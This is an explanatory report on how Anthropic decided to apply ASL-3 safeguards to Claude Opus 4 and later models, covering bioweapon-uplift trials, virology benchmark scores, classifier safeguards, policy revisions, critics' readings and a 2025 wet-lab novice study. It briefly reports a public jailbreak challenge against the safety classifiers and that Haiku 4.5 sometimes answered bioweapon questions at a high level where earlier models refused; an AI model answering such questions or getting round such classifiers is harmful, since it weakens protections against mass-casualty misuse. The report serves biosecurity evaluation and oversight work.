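After February's release, Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model even without proof that the model needed it. When it announced ASL-3 in May, Anthropic wrote that it had "proactively decided" to apply the standard in the lead-up to the release, and that its policy allows a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. In line with this plan, Anthropic concentrated its testing on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, and did not list ruling out ASL-3 for Opus 4 among its priorities.

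The trial probably did not determine whether Opus 4 launched with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. If the multiple had been 1.5, Anthropic would likely have used ASL-3 anyway, for the practice, and could have returned to ASL-2 fairly easily. Because the multiple was 2.53, it needed better evidence before it could return to ASL-2. The trial had more influence on Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic had made no plan to use ASL-3 for practice.

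### The other evidence

Anthropic also had results from several tests without human participants:

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Virology task 1 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Virology task 2 | below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | expert average of 22.1% | above | above |
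| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory skills) | human level on all four parts | reached on three | close on three |

Opus 4's most worrying score was 0.83 on one of the two long virology tasks, which is above the rule-in mark. Anthropic said the model's performance on the two tasks increased its concern, but did not treat the 0.83 as proof.

Both virology scores credit the model with its best work over five attempts, but an attacker might not know which attempt was best. Anthropic preferred the average score on a separate set of biology questions for this reason. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 on those questions but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each. A model that fails five times probably lacks the ability, so counting the best attempt is a cautious way to rule out a danger, but it is too generous to show that one exists.

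Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned both models for three days. They had no pass mark and reported on whether releasing a model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase the risk. They saw substantially more risk with Opus 4 in some parts of the acquisition pathway. They also found critical errors that would have prevented success "for many actors", though a few might notice and correct them. Several of Anthropic's outside testers said Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not say what the difference was, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this.

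Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 on the knowledge questions, and it beat the experts on one fewer question than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. If the test were a good measure of danger, the three models would be about equally dangerous, which contradicts both the trial and the specialists. Discounting a reassuring result because the grading is unreliable is cautious, but in February the same test had helped justify keeping Claude 3.7 Sonnet at ASL-2.

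SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was by then too easy to inform the decision. Opus 4 fell short of the threshold on LAB-Bench only because it was poor at interpreting figures.

Critical failures in the plans had been central to February's case for ASL-2. Every plan in May still contained some, but Anthropic no longer found this sufficient. The change makes sense if the failures were becoming rarer, as Anthropic's September account suggests, because a plan with one mistake still fails but needs much less fixing than a plan with six.

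Anthropic did not publish how it weighed these results, and Ho and Berg began their analysis by asking how exactly it had reached its conclusion. The evidence for concern came mostly from long tasks and from people working with the model, which resemble the feared situation more closely than a set of 33 questions does.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 looked like a modest improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared for ASL-2. Deloitte's specialists saw some progress but not enough to increase harm, and Sonnet 4's multiple of 1.70 was well below 2.8.

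The virology tasks are harder to fit into this account, because Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out mark of 0.50 on both. Anthropic noted that it remained below the rule-in mark of 0.80, but under the policy, the question is whether Anthropic can rule the danger out. Scores between the two marks call for further evaluation, which the uplift trial and the specialists' questioning provided. The case for Sonnet 4 therefore depended on the trial more than the case for Opus 4 did. This dependence is a small concern, because the trial used an earlier and probably weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4.

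The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also limited. In February, that model scored 69.7% on a long virology task. Both of Sonnet 4's scores are lower, yet Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as slightly better, so the scores in the two system cards do not seem comparable. Clearing each model because it resembles the last one also risks the gradual drift that the policy's fixed 2023 baseline guards against. Anthropic called this a "frog-boiling effect" when discussing another test in the same card. Sonnet 4's multiple of 1.70 partly protects against this, because it compares the model with the internet rather than with an earlier Claude.

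### Who decided

As in February, the Frontier Red Team wrote a report, the Alignment Stress Testing team criticized it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided. Anthropic had tested several snapshots of each model, and different snapshots did best in different fields. It included every snapshot's scores in the final report so that the report would show an ability found in any snapshot, even if the released version was weaker in that field.

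Anthropic's policy also required the officer and the chief executive to decide whether the new safeguards met the ASL-3 standard and whether Opus 4 might need ASL-4. An outside expert spent two days testing whether the model could help specialists develop new biological threats and found it about as capable as an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 scored clearly below the level that would worry Anthropic on four of six computational biology tasks. Anthropic was confident in ruling out ASL-4.

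Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the board's members, must receive the decision and the reports behind it before a release. The policy does not require approval from either of them or from anyone outside the company.

### What ASL-3 added

In the trial, the Opus 4 group had access to the full model, without refusals, throughout the task. ASL-3 is meant to keep attackers from getting such access through Anthropic's products or by stealing the model.

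The main safeguard added to the products was a set of real-time classifiers that block a narrow range of harmful information. Although the CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapons, Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological ones. The new safeguards blocked every harmful response when Anthropic reran the biology prompts from a standard safety test.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a harder test, a public challenge in which determined people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who succeeded with the first question, only four succeeded with all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it released were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to defeat. In a preliminary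 trial with 24 people, those using a safeguarded model did no better than those with only the internet.

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to work all the time. It estimated that a highly effective and widely applicable way around them would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. To find such weaknesses quickly, it used slower, more powerful classifiers to examine conversations afterwards, rewarded people who reported problems, and had vendors watch forums and black markets. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it had since given the checks on past conversations lower priority because they had not proved useful enough to act on.

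The safeguards also had a gap that Anthropic disclosed more than a year later. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms contractors use to give feedback on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. That is far fewer than the general public, but the standard was meant to make unfiltered access rare and deliberate.

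To prevent theft, Anthropic concentrated on the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copied them could run Opus 4 without any classifiers. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. For example, employees now needed a second person's approval to access the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. The weights are a very large file, so this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

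Anthropic narrowed the security standard shortly before first having to meet it. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the May 14 change as a minor revision to a footnote. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal a model, and defending against them is very difficult. Anthropic continued to work on that defense, but the revision made the standard easier to meet.

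Anthropic designed its product safeguards on the assumption that attackers would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It acknowledged that the safeguards protect less well against somebody who gets a good plan quickly and then works without AI. The uplift trial partly tested the assumption about attackers' needs. Participants got a lot of planning help from an unsafeguarded Opus 4 in only two days, but somebody following one of their flawed plans would presumably have to come back for more help. The assumption becomes weaker as models produce plans with fewer mistakes.

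### Whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3

Anthropic seems never to have settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it was still evaluating the model and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model had not crossed it. In September it was still calling the decision precautionary.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report, a new kind of regular public assessment of its models. The company wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its successors. It did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and its tests used stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Another written trial of any size would not have resolved any of these uncertainties.

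The Risk Report also repeats the multiple of 2.53, but calls 2.8 simply the "ASL-3 threshold" and leaves out the upper mark of 5. This makes the original decision look stranger, because a model with ASL-3 safeguards now appears below the ASL-3 threshold.

By then, whether Opus 4 had needed ASL-3 no longer mattered much in practice. Anthropic had built the safeguards and applied them to every model whose general capabilities matched or exceeded those of Opus 4. A finding that Opus 4 had not needed them would have been awkward to act on, because Anthropic would have needed a new reference point for all later models.

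In August 2026, according to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons. As the item describes it, this was again a precaution rather than a finding, and it applied to models much newer than Claude Opus 4.

### What Anthropic changed in its policy

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, partly because of this experience. The announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, says that capability thresholds turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its main example is biology, where Claude now passes most of the quick tests, so these tests neither rule out the danger nor establish it. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the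 time they finish.

Anthropic considered ASL-3 itself a success. The policy had led it to build better safeguards, these had proved affordable, and some other companies had introduced similar classifiers. It was more disappointed with the policy's effect on other people's opinions. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and competitors to act, but it had no such evidence for Opus 4. A company can reasonably protect its own model because it is unsure whether the model is dangerous, but that uncertainty is a weak argument for asking everybody else to do the same.

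Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the old threshold for chemical and biological weapons in nearly the same words. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. But the policy no longer organizes its requirements around AI Safety Levels, and instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It does not specify which tests would support such an argument, and Anthropic does not commit to following all the policy's recommendations for the industry if other companies don't.

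The burden of proof therefore stays with the developer, as it did for Opus 4. The new approach also fits what Anthropic did in May 2025, when it set aside its own number because the rest of the evidence worried it. But a company could use the same freedom to explain away a bad result, and outsiders would have no published threshold to hold it to. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organization, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It adds that the new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other companies may treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

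## How outsiders read the ASL-3 decision

Some critics thought the evidence for Anthropic's decision was poor but still approved of the precaution. Others worried more about Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had left at ASL-2. Almost all of them had to rely on the same system card.

### Weak evidence and a justified precaution

Ho and Berg examined eight AI companies' biological risk tests and published their analysis on June 13, 2025, three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

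Both conclusions follow from the same weakness in the tests. Quizzes made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had begun to beat experts on these quizzes, and a high score, unlike a low one, doesn't settle whether a model is dangerous. The tests therefore offered little proof either that Opus 4 was dangerous or that it was safe. Under Anthropic's policy, the lack of proof of safety determined the decision.

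Some invented figures may help. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over the ASL-3 threshold, and then sees test results that are twice as likely if it is over as if it is under. The chance rises to

(0.2 × 2) ÷ (0.2 × 2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.33

The results are weak evidence, and the model is still probably below the threshold. But a one-in-three chance that it isn't is far too high for anyone to claim they have ruled out the danger.

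If the available tests can never rule out the danger, every capable model needs ASL-3 whatever it scores, so activating the standard is weak evidence about any particular model. Ho and Berg wanted harder tests, including laboratory studies perhaps every six months, but doubted that even these would fully settle the question.

### What Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME

TIME covered the decision on release day in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (2025), which drew on an interview with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. Consistent with the system card, Kaplan said Anthropic was not "claiming affirmatively" that it knew the model was risky, only that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

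Kaplan also said Anthropic's modeling suggested that someone might be able to synthesize a pandemic virus with the model's help. Every plan from the uplift trial contained critical failures, but this is compatible with his claim because an attacker would have more time to correct mistakes. However, the claim depends on modeling that Anthropic has not published, so readers of the interview could not judge how reliable it was.

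Perrigo's article says that people did better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models, to a degree Kaplan called "significantly greater". It does not give the multiple of 2.53, or mention that this was below Anthropic's mark of 2.8 and that the plans would not have worked. The comparison with earlier models was also indirect. No group in the May trial used an older Claude, so the comparison depended on Deloitte's revised scores for the February plans. Some later accounts gave the 2.53 figure but wrongly presented it as the result that triggered ASL-3.

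### Opacity and commercial motives

Perrigo pointed out that Anthropic itself judges whether it is following its policy, can change the policy at will, and faces no outside penalty for breaking it beyond damage to its reputation. Claude was by then bringing in more than $2 billion a year. Anthropic answered that the policy gives it a financial reason to build safeguards on time, because it cannot release a model until they are ready.

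Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, was more concerned about how Anthropic interpreted its tests. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he accepted that Opus 4 might be dangerous but saw no adequate explanation of why Sonnet 4 was not. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe. The company gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests the decision depended on. He called the thresholds for the uplift trial and the bioweapons knowledge questions "absurd".

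He also suspected that Anthropic was getting less out of its models than other people could. His example came from a different field, AI research, where Anthropic had reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of tasks, while METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had got 0.51 with an older Claude. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable, but did not explain the difference. If the uplift trial had a similar problem, both models' multiples were too low, and the decision to clear Sonnet 4 was the one most at risk of being wrong.

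One commenter on the post argued that a model should have to do extremely well on current tests before anybody calls it dangerous. The commenter considered these tests a poor guide to real usefulness because they require little long-term memory and no learning on the job. But the commenter could not see why Anthropic had judged one Claude 4 model possibly dangerous and not the other. The 21-point gap between the average scores of the two models' users partly answers this, but Anthropic did not explain why the threshold belonged somewhere in that gap.

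Commercial motives could lead a company to understate or exaggerate a model's danger. Ho and Berg worried that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra safety work, and they suggested that outside testers deserve more trust. A company can also gain from sounding an alarm, because a model that might help build weapons looks powerful. Neither motive explains the Opus 4 decision very well. ASL-3 took a lot of engineering and risked annoying customers, so it would have been an expensive way to advertise. The suspicion of too little testing or reporting fits Sonnet 4 better, because it was the cheaper model, it did not get the new restrictions, and Anthropic gave outsiders less reason to accept the result.

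Stein-Perlman doubted that test results affect companies' safeguards much in practice. The Opus 4 decision partly supports this view, though not in the way he feared. Anthropic had planned to give its next most advanced model stronger protection before it knew how that model would score.

### Too late or too cautious

In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Steven Adler (2025), who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, treated the decision as a warning about other developers. He argued that Anthropic had no secret technique, so others would match Opus 4 within months. Some would take fewer precautions, and some might release a model that anyone could download and run without safeguards. He found Anthropic's documentation impressive but doubted that the company had pushed its models to their limits in testing. He wanted laws that require testing, perhaps with a minimum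 testing period so that careful companies would not fall behind those that rushed.

Adler was right about the pace, at least judging by companies' own statements. Stein-Perlman (2025) recounted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that by late August four companies had said their models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Adler's reading of the decision itself is weaker. He reported correctly that Anthropic could not rule the danger out, but he wrote that Opus 4 was the first model to "demonstrate" a certain level of bioweapons capability, which Anthropic had been careful not to claim. Adler allowed that Anthropic might be mistaken, because few people want to attack others with a biological weapon and laboratory materials may be harder to get than Anthropic supposed. He did not think it wise to rely on either possibility.

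Brent and McKelvey, who first published their argument on June 12, 2025, thought companies had been too relaxed. They held that safety assessments underestimate the risk because they are based on the false assumption that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge. If so, Anthropic's precaution probably came late, since the company had cleared its earlier models partly because people using them still made fatal errors. They warned in the version RAND published in December that flawed assessments may create a false sense of security. One of their main examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult bench work from written sources, but it is only one case, and keeping cells alive is a different skill from making explosives.

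Peppin and co-authors (2025) offer the best support here for calling the ASL-3 decision overcautious, although their review, presented at a computing conference in June, did not assess the decision. The review describes research on AI and biological risk as young and often speculative, and concludes that current models pose no immediate risk. However, its first version appeared in December 2024, so "current" meant models older than Claude Opus 4. And if the research is too thin to show that models are dangerous, it presumably can't show that a much better model is safe either.

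### From a written plan to a laboratory

All these readings face the same difficulty, which is that a better plan does not necessarily give a person a better chance of making anything. Ho and Berg described two forms of this objection. Laboratory work takes physical skill learned by doing, and it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. They thought skeptics somewhat overstated the first point, because expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles. As for the second, quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory.

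These obstacles can make success rarer for everyone without changing the multiple. In an invented example, 10% of people write a workable plan without a model and 25% do so with one, and 4% of those with a workable plan in either group then succeed in the laboratory. Overall, 0.4% succeed without the model and 1% with it, so the multiple is still 2.5.

The multiple shrinks if people without a model would have fixed their plans eventually. It also shrinks if people who needed a model to write the plan are worse at lab work than those who didn't, which seems likely, since someone who can write a good plan unaided probably knows some biology. But none of the plans in Anthropic's trial was workable, so there were no success rates to compare, only scores for partial progress.

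Anthropic replied to skeptics in September 2025. It presented the trial results as evidence that an AI model could plausibly help a nonexpert attacker more than other tools do, but did not claim that they settled the matter. It argued that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a website cannot help when something goes wrong halfway through an unfamiliar process. Cheaper and more standardized laboratory supplies have also lowered some material barriers. Anthropic called an attack with AI help a low-probability event with very severe consequences, and admitted that its own staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

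The only laboratory evidence Anthropic could offer was its 2024 pilot with eight people, which had shown no uplift. Everybody did well, so Claude had almost no room to help. If each group had four people, and all four succeeded at a task with a model while three did without one, chance alone would produce a difference that large in the model's favor half the time.

To get stronger evidence, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a much larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. Anthropic expected to learn from the control group how much a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back, and from the comparison between groups how much AI helps.

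### The 2025 laboratory trial

The nonprofit Active Site ran the study in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but none involved a dangerous virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus.

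The trial by Hong and colleagues avoided several weaknesses of Anthropic's written trials. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, and only four of its members later reported occasional use. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

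The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last week. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants did not encounter the main product safeguard that Anthropic had added under ASL-3.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
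|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a typical task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

On the main measure, five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so there was no sign of an advantage. The AI group did better at growing cells, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success at growing cells fell just short of statistical significance, but was significant when the researchers left out people who had missed many sessions.

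Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with an 86% probability that the effect was positive. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In its summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site described the pattern as a positive trend.

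The results of Anthropic's written trial were similar. People using Opus 4 scored much higher, but no one produced a workable plan. In both trials, AI seems to have helped novices get further without helping more of them finish. This may be because novices can follow good instructions but can't tell when an instruction is wrong. In the laboratory, models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells but often made mistakes about the DNA task, and AI users requested the right materials about as often as the control group.

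During the study, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. People who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting.

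Two studies from the same month also show the gap between computer work and bench work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models clearly outperformed novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer, and sometimes outperformed experts. Skeptics had long said that help with computer tasks would not necessarily carry over to the laboratory, and in mid-2025 it mostly did not.

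The trial's evidence on tacit knowledge is mixed. More than half of the control group learned to grow cells with no teacher and no AI, although people usually learn this from a mentor and Hong and colleagues had expected it to be much harder. That fits Anthropic's suggestion after the pilot that tacit knowledge may be a smaller barrier than many had supposed, and it partly supports Brent and McKelvey. But only 7% of the same group completed all three core tasks. The pilot's easy protocols had made laboratory work look more accessible than it is.

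### The trial and the May decision

Anthropic had derived its thresholds of 2.8 and 5 for a real-world trial, and this trial resembled one much more closely than any written plan did. Both intervals in the table have an upper limit of 2.62, which is below 2.8. By that threshold alone, mid-2025 models would have counted as an acceptable risk.

The trial's design makes that reading doubtful. The researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Participants could choose among three companies' models, so the trial did not measure Opus 4 in particular. They worked part-time for eight weeks, while Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker with up to a year. Ho and Berg had pointed out in June that a laboratory study can overstate uplift by providing equipment an attacker would lack, and understate it by being short and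 using less motivated people. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but few participants did. They calculated that this left them a 73% chance of detecting an effect that tripled the odds of finishing. Opus 4 had multiplied scores for written plans by 2.53. If AI had multiplied the control group's 6.6% completion rate by the same factor, about 17% of the AI group would have finished, slightly less than a tripling of the odds. The trial would have missed an effect of that size about one time in three.

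The results lower the probability that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but they do not show that it was under. They are also a poor basis for blaming Anthropic in hindsight, because most experts would have guessed wrong too. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, or about 2.3 times as many. The virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% without AI and 40% with it.

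Learning the real results changed the forecasters' views only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters for their estimate if a later trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, a fivefold uplift that Anthropic had associated with significant additional risk. Their estimate of an outbreak roughly doubled under that scenario.

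Anthropic could not have waited for the trial in any case, because it began five weeks after the release of Opus 4 and its results came out nine months after that release. In lessons published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors writes that it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He concludes that companies should build safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop, and they improve with use. Anthropic's reason for activating ASL-3 early was similar.

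The same article contains an argument for waiting. A company that keeps control of its model can tighten the safeguards after release, so a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. On this reasoning, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its old product safeguards and added the classifiers once the evidence was stronger. It could not have delayed the security upgrades in the same way, because improving security later would not recover a stolen copy of the model.

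## Later Claude models: releases without a trial, then a trial with PhD-level experts

Between August and October 2025, Anthropic released three more models without running new uplift trials on them, and instead compared them with earlier Claude models on automated tests. In November it used human participants again for Claude Opus 4.5, this time PhD-level experts, because it now wanted to know whether the model needed ASL-4.

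### Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's policy requires a full assessment only if a model is "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic fully assessed. A model qualifies if it has had either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computation, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), which accompanied Claude Opus 4.1 in August, the model met neither condition, though Anthropic gave no compute figures. The policy therefore required no new tests. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but it did not run an uplift trial, have experts question the model or do new testing with governments. It released Opus 4.1 under ASL-3 as a precaution, as it had Opus 4.

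The two models' scores were close. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 0.86 and 0.67, against 0.84 and 0.72 for Opus 4. In August, Anthropic described the lower score on the second task as slightly poorer performance in designing viral sequences. A month later, in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic instead explained that it had not used a helpful-only model for that test. Refusals had probably lowered the score. Opus 4.1 was getting ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so this made no difference, but it could matter a lot for a model given weaker safeguards because of its low scores.

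Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. Before testing was complete, it had prepared to release the model under ASL-3, and it confirmed that choice because the model outscored Opus 4.1 on many tests. Anthropic again ran no uplift trial and brought in no outside experts on biological weapons. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the virology tasks, both above the rule-in threshold of 0.80, but Anthropic still called ASL-3 a precaution, as it had for Opus 4.

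Skipping the novice trial is easy to defend for ASL-3. Anthropic had already built the safeguards, and applying them by mistake would have meant some unnecessary blocking. A trial could at most have shown that the model didn't need them, which Anthropic was not trying to show.

Relying on automated tests is harder to defend for ASL-4, where Anthropic used them to rule a danger out. Its main evidence in biology was a set of six computational tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below the rule-out bar on only three. Anthropic noted that models could do well on some of these tasks by finding published answers, so the scores may have exaggerated the model's ability. It also had a set of creative biology questions, but did not consider them strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4. On this basis, it said it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4. Two months later, Anthropic tested a model with similar automated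 biology scores in a trial with people, and was less confident about ruling out ASL-4 for that model.

### Haiku 4.5 and the limits of comparison

Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and faster model, came out in October under ASL-2. Anthropic again used only automated tests, this time to show that the model did not need the stronger safeguards. It argued that Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4, which was also at ASL-2.

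| | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Virology task 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Safeguards | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |

(Scores for the older models vary a little from card to card.)

Anthropic counted Haiku 4.5 as clearly below Sonnet 4 on three of five tests and concluded that the results together ruled out the need for ASL-3. Two of the results don't rule it out individually under Anthropic's own thresholds. A score of 0.76 on a virology task falls in the middle zone that calls for further evaluation, and 0.32 on the Virology Capabilities Test is above the expert average of 0.22. The conclusion therefore depended on the comparison with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had cleared partly because of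 the May 2025 novice trial. That trial was the only part of this chain of evidence with human participants, and they had used a different model.

Each virology task has one part on designing genetic sequences and another on laboratory protocols. Haiku 4.5's low score on the second task came from the sequence part, where it scored 0.19. On the protocol parts it scored 0.88 and 0.87, higher than Opus 4.1's 0.85 and 0.79. Participants in uplift trials write plans and protocols, so Haiku 4.5 might be about as useful to them as an ASL-3 model.

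But protocol scores are a poor guide to uplift. Sonnet 4 also scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on both protocol parts, yet its users wrote much lower-scoring plans in the May trial. The full virology scores did rank those two models correctly, so comparing models on automated tests has some value. But these tests don't measure how much a person would get out of a model by asking follow-up questions, checking the answers and putting them together. Nobody published a measurement of that for Haiku 4.5.

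Anthropic also disclosed that Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave high-level answers to harmful questions on subjects such as biological weapons, apparently treating the questions as academic. Its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, had refused such questions. Anthropic judged the answers far too general to help anyone cause harm and said it was working on the problem. Still, refusals matter more for an ASL-2 model like Haiku 4.5, because it lacks the ASL-3 classifiers as a backup.

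### The expert trial for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic did a full assessment of Opus 4.5, which it released in late November, six months after Opus 4. The assessment included an uplift trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to work with. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric. The comparison was the same as in the novice trials, and the assisted group used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic later reported that 10 people worked with the model and 11 without it.

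The rubric included 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic stated in advance that it would treat a multiple above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the assisted group, as an important sign of increasing capability. It did not say that either would trigger ASL-4. It called both thresholds "highly conservative" and warned that it might change them, partly because writing a good protocol may have little to do with carrying one out.

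Anthropic compared the results with those from similar trials of two earlier models:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with the model | 0.403 | 0.498 | 0.668 | |
| Uplift multiple | 1.32 | 1.82 | 1.97 | above 2 |
| Implied control average | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 | |
| Implied gap between the groups | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.33 | |
| Average critical failures with the model | 9.57 | 8.36 | 5.8 | below 4.5 |

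The implied control averages come from dividing each assisted average by its multiple. For Opus 4.5 this is

0.668 ÷ 1.97 ≈ 0.34

Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first signal and missed the second by more. The control group averaged 0.339, so the assisted group needed an average just above 0.678, one percentage point more than it got. If one of the assisted group's ten members had scored about 10 percentage points higher, its average would have been twice the control group's. To reach the second signal, the model's users would have had to make an average of 1.3 fewer critical failures each than they did.

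The improvement since Opus 4 also looks smaller when measured by the multiple than by the gap between the groups. The multiple rose by only 8%, from 1.82 to 1.97, while the gap grew by almost half, from 22 points to 33. The Opus 4.5 control group did better than the earlier one, which held the multiple down.

### Four days instead of two

The control group in the Opus 4.5 trial probably scored better because participants had four days, whereas those in the Opus 4 trial had two. Anthropic therefore divided each model's average score by that of its own control group, which had the same amount of time.

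Dividing the Opus 4.5 average by the older control average would have given a more dramatic result:

0.668 ÷ 0.274 ≈ 2.4

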